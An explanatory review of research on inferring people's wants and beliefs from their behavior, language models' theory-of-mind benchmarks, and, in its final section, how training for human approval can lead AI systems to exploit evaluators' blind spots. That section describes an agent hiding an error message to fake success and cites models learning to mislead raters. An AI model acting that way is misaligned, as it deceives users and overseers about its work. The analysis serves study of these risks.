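For every account of a person who pursues what they want with ordinary human failings, there is another that fits the same behavior, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it. The second account is almost as simple as the first, because reversing both what the person wants and how they pursue it takes very little code. A system that acted on the reversed account would aim for what the person most wants to avoid.

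These two results about simplicity are proved for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Some such condition is necessary, because someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation and every other explanation is very long. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help identify the correct explanation either, since the explanation in which the man wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy itself.

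Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept as correct is more complex than the ones in the table, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that after centuries of trying nobody has found a simple method for inferring wants from behavior. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favors the wrong explanations, and even if they aren't, the correct explanation only ties with the wrong ones, so simplicity still doesn't identify it.

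### The same problem in economics

Economists have known since the 1990s that they face a version of this problem. In *dynamic discrete choice*, they infer preferences from a series of decisions, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard method uses nearly the same mathematics as maximum causal entropy IRL. It assumes much more about people than Armstrong and Mindermann do, because it fixes the Boltzmann formula in advance. From the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action, an economist can then work out

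$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

How often a person chooses each of two actions reveals only the difference between the actions' values, and each value combines an immediate reward with what the person expects to happen later. There are far more unknowns than equations. For a person with two possible actions in each of ten situations, behavior supplies ten numbers, which are the probabilities of choosing the first action in each situation. The unknowns are 20 rewards, 180 numbers describing where the person thinks each action leads, and a discount rate.

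Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, which is like the man who wants to take exactly the steps he takes, except that the behavior is partly random. The reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The value of being in any situation is then $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$. Since the future is always worth zero, the person's beliefs about it make no difference, and this reward function fits their behavior perfectly under any beliefs.

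Economists usually make up for the missing information with assumptions. The most common is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This removes the 180 unknown numbers, but it also made the IRL system misread the man who didn't know that his café had closed. Economists also often assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation. A study of serialized fiction, for example, assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from then on. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit past behavior perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

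### Recovering beliefs when the want is known

An economist who already knows what people want can instead infer what they believe. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this with professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. The server chooses whether to aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The researchers used match records to estimate how often each kind of serve lands in and wins the point, then worked out what the servers would have to believe about those chances for their choices to make sense.

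Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always serving in the best direction, if Djokovic did not adapt. They attribute such shortfalls mainly to wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, and much less to an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

However, knowing what the server wants was not quite enough, because the inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server plans. The researchers tried three versions of their model, in which the server plans for the current serve, the current point, or the whole game. The whole-game version implied that servers were far too pessimistic compared with the actual results, and the researchers nearly always rejected it. The current-point version usually fitted best.

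Other researchers find little error to explain. In theory, a server who mixes directions well wins equally often with each, since otherwise he should use the better one more. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's results fit the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from whether researchers account for where the server aimed his previous serves. When they did, they rejected the hypothesis that each direction was equally likely to win the point for nine of ten pairings of server and receiver, compared with only two when they didn't. So whether a player looks mistaken depends partly on what the researcher includes in the situation.

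A coding agent that takes for granted that the user wants a working program can infer the user's beliefs in the same way.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a system that only predicts behavior, without needing to know why people do what they do, avoids these problems only in familiar situations. They write about predicting AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that fits their assumptions. They assume that the agent always takes the action it thinks best and has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the situations where the observer has watched it. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize, but not what it believes would happen in other situations.

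In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Of its patients, 40% have healthy blood pressure. The AI is then given patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The table shows how often each treatment works. The last two rows are two sets of beliefs the AI might hold, both of which fit everything seen so far:

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
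|---|---|---|
| Seen so far, healthy blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Seen so far, unhealthy blood pressure | 33% | 33% |
| Taking the second drug, according to one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI has never seen what happens when a drug corrects the blood pressure of the other 60%, and its past choices do not depend on what it believes about that 60%. It will now choose B under one set of beliefs and A under the other.

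Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment A if B would still do better when B fails every patient whose blood pressure the drug has changed and A cures every one of them. If $z$ is the share of patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, and $A$ and $B$ are the success rates among those patients, the condition is

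$$z B > z A + (1 - z)$$

Here the left side is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ and the right side is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8$, so the observer can't rule out A. If 80% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, the left side would be 0.8 and the right side 0.6, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Prediction therefore works better when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

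Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could hold. But the observer cannot rule out any beliefs if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, or if the observer can assume nothing about what the agent is maximizing. Partial knowledge of the agent's goal still puts useful limits on its possible beliefs, though weaker ones than full knowledge would.

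These results are about what an observer can know for certain. An observer who thinks one set of beliefs is more likely than the other can still make a good guess, but must base that judgment on something other than the agent's past behavior.

### Shared assumptions and new environments

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope a few of them would let a system learn the rest from data.

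Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random rules out the possibility that the man hates every step he takes. It also lets Alice's admirers rule out that everyone secretly wants the opposite of what they pursue. But it doesn't rule out that the man wants exactly the steps he takes, because he would then always get what he wants. Ruling that out requires a further assumption, such as that people care about where they end up.

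People's assumptions also vary, so a system that relies on human assumptions has to use those of particular people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another study in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

Another approach is to change the circumstances and watch what the person does. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their reward function, apart from a constant. Suppose the two men at the start of this section both learn for certain that the café is open. The man who values lunch at 10 will give it up for a sandwich worth 15, and the man who values it at 30 will not.

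The test works only if both men believe what they are told. If the man who values lunch at 30 distrusts the message so much that his confidence rises only from 30% to 33%, lunch is worth about 10 to him in expectation, and he will take the sandwich too. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the person knows how each environment works and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Adding more environments cannot overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the person would behave in every situation, including how they would respond to every message.

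### Learning the biases from data

A system might also learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people moving around a grid where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to temptation, or misjudged how often their moves would go wrong. There were 12 kinds of simulated people, counting versions with and without random noise.

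The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each demonstrator planned, assuming that the demonstrator planned the same way on every grid. Because of the theorem, they needed more than this assumption. In one version, the system was given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and used them to learn how the demonstrator planned. In another, it was given no rewards but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted its estimates of both the planning and the rewards. The researchers also tested this second version without the initial training in perfect planning.

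They scored each method by planning a route with the rewards it had inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the route earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids. The prediction scores are all fairly low because several moves are often equally good.

| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
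|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Calculate plans exactly, without a learned network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method with no starting point predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This illustrates the theorem, because the system found a combination of planning and rewards that fit the behavior well but had little to do with what the demonstrator wanted. A developer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen this one.

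Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network that plans only approximately. They base this on the perfect demonstrator, with which exact calculation earned 98.1% and the approximate network about 87%. Across all 12 demonstrators, though, exact calculation did worse than both successful learning methods, because it earned only about 9% with two of the noisy ones. Real people are noisy, so the case for learning biases may be stronger than the researchers conclude. But they didn't test real people, who may also plan differently from one task to the next.

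### Asking people what they believe

The simplest way to find out what someone believes is to ask. If the man says the café is probably closed, a system that trusts him can conclude that he values lunch there highly. But an answer is also behavior, so the system has to assume that what people say matches the beliefs they act on.

Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, found a difference between where players said it was best to aim their serves and where the serves landed. They asked eight college tennis players to name the best spots to aim, marked those spots with tape, and had the players serve at them. Aiming closer to the lines makes a serve harder to return but more likely to land out. The researchers compared each stated target with the center of where the serves landed, separately for each player, each of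 four target areas, and first and second serves. The stated target was closer to the lines in 57 of 64 cases. The players' actual serves were also much closer to the best spots the researchers calculated than their stated targets were.

A system that believed what the players said would have overestimated how reckless they were. The landing marks cannot show whether a player aimed somewhere safer than the tape or aimed at the tape and kept missing in the same direction. Some players also heard others choose their targets, which may have influenced them.

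People probably know less about how they aim a serve than about what they believe is installed on their computer. Asking them is likely to work well for plain facts like whether a package is installed, if the system knows which fact to ask about.

### Where each approach meets the problem

A system that only predicts behavior can put off working out what people want, because all the explanations that fit a person's policy predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact start from an observer who can already predict everything. The system has to choose among the explanations when it must act on what the person wants, as with the taxi, or predict the person's behavior in a situation unlike any it has seen. Learning from ratings does not avoid this problem, since a high rating may reflect what the rater wants or a false belief about what the system did.

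Standard IRL answers the question by assuming that the person knows the facts. A system that models beliefs has to face it from the start, and it answers with a prior. For the two men and the café, every choice has the same probability under both readings, so the evidence cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{values lunch at 10} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{values lunch at 30} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{values lunch at 10})}{P(\text{values lunch at 30})}$$

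If the system starts with an 80% probability that the man values lunch at 10 and a 20% probability that he values it at 30, a thousand trips will not change those probabilities. It will estimate that lunch is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 14$ to him, so it will not call a taxi that costs 20. If it starts with only a 40% probability that he values lunch at 10, its estimate will be 22, and it will call the taxi. A designer checking such a system therefore has to look at where its prior came from, because the system would fit the man's behavior equally well with either prior.

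Some decisions do not depend on the prior. Rawat and Rust point to recent proofs that certain predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, and this can also be true of ways of helping. If the taxi costs 5, both men gain from the ride, so the system can call the taxi without knowing which of them it is serving.

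## What language models do with a user's mistaken belief

A language model learns how to handle a user's mistaken belief from training on text and then, usually, on people's ratings, without a hand-written planner or list of possible beliefs. Tests from 2024 to 2026 place language models between behavior prediction and belief modeling. They can usually say what someone believes when asked, but they often fail to take that belief into account when they predict what the person will do or decide how to help.

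In the story of Maxi, these three abilities are to say where he thinks the chocolate is, to predict where he will look for it, and to fetch it from the drawer for him.

### From beliefs to behavior

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear measure of the gap between stating a person's belief and predicting what follows from it. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that Mary cannot see into the can.

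Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to know about the mold? Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? And if she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows five of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added in a later version.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
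|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 15%, which guessing cannot explain. It called the behavior unreasonable in most of the stories, so it was judging people by facts that only the reader knows. Three-year-olds make a similar error when they expect Maxi to look in the drawer.

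Asking a model to think step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her with it. GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbor would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. Thinking step by step, it reasoned that the neighbor would put safety first and chose animal control, without considering whether the neighbor could know about the snake. Across all the stories, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behavior from 49.5% to 62.8%.

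Reminding the model of its own answer to the first question worked much better, raising GPT-4o's score on behavior to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 96.9%. Claude's score on judgments rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, though GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. The models could often use a belief when the prompt stated it, but they did not reliably do so without the reminder.

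The high scores in the first column may overstate the models' ability to track what a character knows. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on that question and 22.1% on behavior, as would be expected if it tended to answer "no" regardless of the story. Models also predicted behavior much better in stories about healthcare products, and Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made them more alert there. If so, some correct predictions came from caution about medicines rather than from tracking what the customer knew.

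In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß asked whether models lack the ability to use a character's beliefs to predict behavior, or have it and fail to use it. They tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognized what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behavior to 63.2%. Briefly training it on a solved example before each question raised that accuracy to 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it.

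Much of the failure on these stories could be fixed, but a fix for one use of a belief did not carry over to another. With a solved example in the prompt, Llama's score on behavior rose to 66.0%, while its score on judgments fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The models also did badly on DynToM, a test in which people's mental states change over several scenes. Even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt, the best of the three models answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly.

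Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the strongest models. Its size also depends on how researchers collect the answers. On the same set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgments in Gu and colleagues' tests and 26.2% in Saxena and colleagues' tests.

### Expecting people to choose well

Predicting what someone will do also requires knowing how they choose given their beliefs. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with gambles. Suppose someone can choose between \$5 for certain and a 50% chance of \$12. The gamble is worth \$6 on average, but many people prefer the certain \$5.

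The researchers took almost 10,000 problems of this type from an existing record of people's choices and asked models to predict those choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people did.

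Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and their correlation with people's choices was 0.48. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from a person's choices to their preferences. Models saw 47 choices between groups of candies and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular candy. For example, someone who takes a red candy when they could have had a blue and a green one together seems to like red more than someone who had no other option. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings.

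The two results are consistent because people also assume that others choose more rationally than they actually do. The models seem to have learned how people explain behavior better than how people behave. A program that agrees closely with human observers, as in the studies of food trucks and mazes, may therefore be making the same mistake.

A model that expects too much of people could misread the Python user's repeated request the same way standard IRL does. Liu and colleagues showed that models overrate how well people reason, but the gambles in their experiments stated all the odds, so nobody had a false belief about them. The experiments used models from 2024, and they did not ask people to predict one another's choices, so it is unclear whether a person would have predicted any better. *SimpleToM* shows that models can also overrate what people know.

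### Using the belief to help

The *BASIS* benchmark measures whether models use a mistaken belief to solve the user's problem. Ruan and colleagues built 390 cases like the Python one: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. In one, a Western home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock concentrate. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste blend. GPT-5 corrected the cook's assumption and explained a better way to prepare the paste.

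The tested model receives the user's request and what the user has seen, but not the user's belief or the true situation. In the *separate* condition, the researchers ask for the user's belief, background and a solution in three unconnected calls, so the call for a solution is an ordinary request for help. In the *guided* condition, they use a single prompt to tell the model to infer the belief and background and base its solution on them. Another model then marks the answers against a checklist written for each case.

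The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the four subject areas. In the last column, the model's input also includes ten earlier turns of the user's interaction.

| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, guided | Solution, guided, with ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
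| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Guided prompting raised every model's average, by 13 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and by 2 for Qwen3.5-9B, but Claude Sonnet 5's solutions to the preference cases got slightly worse.

To test whether the guided prompt worked simply by making the models think longer, Ruan and colleagues told models to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's mental state. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 25.97 with this prompt, hardly better than with a plain request, and 37.45 when it considered the user's beliefs. As in the example of the snake in the toolbox, more reasoning helped little if it left out what the person knew.

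Another experiment tested whether the content of the belief mattered. The researchers gave models a correct description of the user's belief, the correct background, both, or a belief and background taken at random from another case. Correct information generally improved the solutions, while the shuffled information made them worse on average for every model, so not just any text about a user's beliefs helps. But part of the gain may have come from learning facts about the problem, since a correct description of a mistake also reveals some of those facts. For example, saying that the Python user *wrongly* believes the package is missing reveals that the package is there.

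Showing the models ten earlier turns helped much more than the guided prompt did, and raised GPT-5.6-Sol's guided score from 37.5 to 68.4. Without those turns, the models had only the request and a short observation, and could not inspect a computer or kitchen. A real coding agent can check which environment is active, so the low scores are partly due to missing evidence.

All 390 cases in *BASIS* contain a mistaken belief, so it cannot detect a model that doubts its users too much. A model that always assumed the user was wrong might do well. The household tasks in *MindHelper* do test restraint, because the robot has to stay silent until a false belief gets in someone's way. Models that chose an action directly from each scene intervened correctly and on time in at most about 12% of cases. A system that kept a separate table of what each person believed did so in 37%, but it also had other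 additions, including a component that decided when to act, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the table.

Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further cases. They rewarded it for inferring the user's belief and background as well as for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. In one software case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on incorrect certificate paths. The original model suggested tidying up the paths, while the trained one found that the program was not passing on its security settings.

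The training cases covered preferences, software and education but not culture, yet the score on culture rose by 9 points. So the model had learned something that carried over to a new subject. It is less clear whether the rewards for inferring beliefs caused the gain, because the researchers compared the trained model only with the original and not with one rewarded for solutions alone.

A language model wrote the beliefs and requests in *BASIS*, so the mistakes may be neater and easier to recognize than real ones. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested. Human experts checked 300 of its marks and agreed with 83% to 87% of them, depending on what it was marking. Any favoritism by the judge toward its own answers would distort comparisons between models more than the main findings, which compare two prompts given to the same model.

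Tests that score task outcomes rather than how a model handles beliefs provide some further support. In HiddenBench, several AI agents each hold part of the information they need. Telling the agents to consider what the others knew raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 71.5 to 79.2.

### Mistaken requests in real coding sessions

To find out how common such requests are, Ruan and colleagues had software experts read 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. The experts judged the instructions flawed in 47. Of these, 24 were incomplete, 14 were incorrect and 9 were both. The experts traced 25 of the flaws to the user's limited view of the project, and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or assumptions. Following the instructions literally would not have completed the task in any of the 47 conversations.

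| What the agent did with a flawed instruction | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked a question but kept the user's mistaken framing | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognized the problem and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

The middle row matches the agent that asks "Shall I reinstall the package?" Agents in this row detected that something was unclear, but their questions could not reveal the mistake.

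The 47% probably overstates how often users get things wrong. The sample included only conversations with more than eight turns, which leaves out requests that an agent handled quickly. An instruction can also be incomplete without involving a false belief, and only 23 of the 100 contained something incorrect. The figure for agents that adapted is based on nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to a third.

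The study does not establish why agents so rarely adapted. They may not have noticed the users' mistakes, or they may have noticed and followed the instruction anyway, perhaps because training on people's ratings had favored going along with users. An agent's visible behavior would be the same in either case.

### What happens inside the models

Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's internal activity by *probing*, which means training a simple program to read some property from that activity. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues found that models' internal activity carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

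Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does so in four steps:

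1. As it reads, the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the tags of the matching character and container alongside each drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their tags to find the tag of the right drink, which is "second drink".
4. It uses that tag to look back through the story and fetch the word "coffee".

They tested this account with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied its internal activity at the end of the question from the second run into the first. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so it had retrieved the word by that layer. When they copied it from a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. On the proposed account, this happened because the middle layers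 held the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. The researchers found these effects consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another tag that links Bob and Carla. When asked what Bob believes about Carla's cup, the model uses this link to fetch what Carla did.

These experiments *steer* a model by changing its internal activity. Unlike probing, they can show that the tags help cause the answers. But Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results do not explain its failures. The stories also state who can see whom, whereas *SimpleToM* leaves the reader to work out that a Pringles can is opaque. Each container is filled only once, so a character who did not see it filled has no belief about its contents rather than a false one. The researchers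 did find the same mechanism in stories from another test, BigToM, about whether a character noticed a sudden change.

The results bear on whether a good predictor has to model beliefs. Much of this mechanism would work equally well for tracking which drink is in which container, regardless of what anyone believes. The link between observer and observed is closer to a model of belief, because it makes the answer depend on what a particular person could see. But it covers only one source of belief. The Python user's belief came from an error message, and these experiments do not show how a model would represent that.

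Prakash and colleagues also suggest that a model might work this way because the questions come after the text, so it stores the pieces as it reads and combines them when a question calls for them. If models handle requests for help similarly, a model might never work out a user's belief unless something in the prompt calls for it. This is a conjecture, though it would fit the large effect of reminders in *SimpleToM* and of guided prompts in *BASIS*. The steering experiments changed a model's answers to questions about beliefs, but did not test whether changing a represented belief would change how the model helps someone.

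### What passing a test proves

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. Michal Kosinski found in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had reported in 2023 that models failed such tasks after small changes that should not trouble a person.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, argue that both findings can be right because one concerns whether a model gives the same answers as people and the other concerns whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with multiplication, where a table of stored answers can give the right product without any calculation.

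Their other comparison is with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead is supposed to show that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing anything, but this would not prove that children pass the same way or that the test is useless for children.

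Hu and colleagues also warn that failures can mislead, because a modified task may demand careful reading or general reasoning that has little to do with beliefs. Successes on well-known tasks are hard to interpret too, since companies can keep training their models on the tasks that critics publish.

The method matters to a user who needs help mainly because it determines which new cases a model will get right. For example, a stored answer about chocolate in cupboards won't help a user whose Python program is broken.

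Some tests allow shortcuts their designers did not intend. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as the cake was moved, the answer is where it went, and there is no need to follow the chain. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 3 of the 120 questions at the deepest level depended on a different event for each person in the chain.

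You et al. wrote new stories without this shortcut and tested four recent models on them. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% on questions about one person's belief to 20.0% on questions about a chain of four people. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People answered 33.3% of the questions correctly overall, although they could not reread the stories while answering.

Long chains of beliefs about beliefs are rare in requests for help, but chains of two are common. For example, a user who writes "use the other one" believes that the assistant knows which one they mean. Four models had to answer questions about a story without working through it first. GPT-6 Sol got 62.0% of the questions about two people right, and the other three models got between 33% and 49%.

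A model can also answer correctly while misunderstanding what people believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly think Bob knows that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. To expose such errors, the researchers asked models to list the relevant beliefs of everyone in 895 stories. The best model had an F1 score of about 62 out of 100. Models had particular trouble tracking which facts each person knew or shared. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists after people had checked its work on 21 stories, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between two models.

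In all these tests, the model answers questions about a story. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that this measures *literal* theory of mind, while people usually care about *functional* theory of mind, which is how well a model adapts its behavior to others. They had models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could do well at either kind and poorly at the other. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player could correctly predict that its partner will play rock again and still fail to play paper.

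*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games to compare 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less, with an average payoff of 18.5. When it had to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average rose to 27.8, about the same as people's.

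Prompting a model to consider the other side seems to have helped again, but the predictions complicate that explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 under the same prompt, even though it predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin toss would. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

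GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are harder to dismiss. The opponents differed in how far they reasoned about the player, and GPT-5 adjusted to each of them and did better than people. But the game rewards outguessing an opponent. An assistant could use the same skill to correct a user's mistake or to take advantage of it, and a high score in the game doesn't indicate which it would do.

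## How training for approval exploits blind spots

Whether an AI system uses its grasp of a person's mistake to help or to mislead them depends partly on what its training rewarded. Training that rewards approval can produce a system that exploits blind spots, even if its developers want an honest one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's approval of a system's work depends on what they believe the system did.
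2. From many examples of approval, a predictor learns which work people will approve of.
3. Training changes the system so that its work scores higher with the predictor.
4. On some tasks, the system can give a false impression of success more easily than it can succeed.
5. So on those tasks, training favors the false impression.

The agent that hides the Python user's error message fits this pattern, because deleting the line that causes the error is easier than working out that the program is running in the wrong environment.

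Premise 1 leads to harm only when users' beliefs differ from the facts. If users run the program and check its output before rating the agent, their approval will follow the facts closely. It won't if they lack the time or skill to check, or if they can't see what matters. Users may also suspect that the agent hid an error, in which case seeing no errors won't impress them.

Premise 2 requires people's mistakes to follow a pattern. Random slips cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if most raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the predictor learns to reward confidence. A perfect predictor would reproduce every such mistake, as the human simulator does in the case of the diamond and the vault. Real predictors also make mistakes that people don't share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that learned to write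 barely readable summaries because they got high automatic scores. Anyone who looked at the summaries could see that they were bad, so the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring, not a mistake that readers would make.

Developers can weaken premise 3 by also rewarding other things, such as passing tests or matching known answers, and by limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point. Approval then has less influence, but the other rewards protect against a false impression only if the checks behind them can detect it. A test that checks whether a program runs without errors would still reward the agent that hid the error.

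Premise 4 is false for many everyday requests, because doing the task is easier than faking it. Training also strengthens only behavior that the system already produces occasionally, so it can't favor a false impression that the system never gives. The premise is most likely to hold for tasks that are hard to do and hard to check. A more capable system can do more tasks properly, but it can also give more convincing false impressions, so greater capability could make the problem better or worse.

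### How a run looks to the evaluator

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this argument into a theorem. They consider an evaluator who compares records of what an agent did but sees only part of what happened. Let $s$ be everything that happened in one run and $o(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees. The *return* $G(s)$ is the total true reward of the run. From what they see, the evaluator gives each possible run $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$. The return as it looks to the evaluator is then an average over the runs they think possible:

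$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

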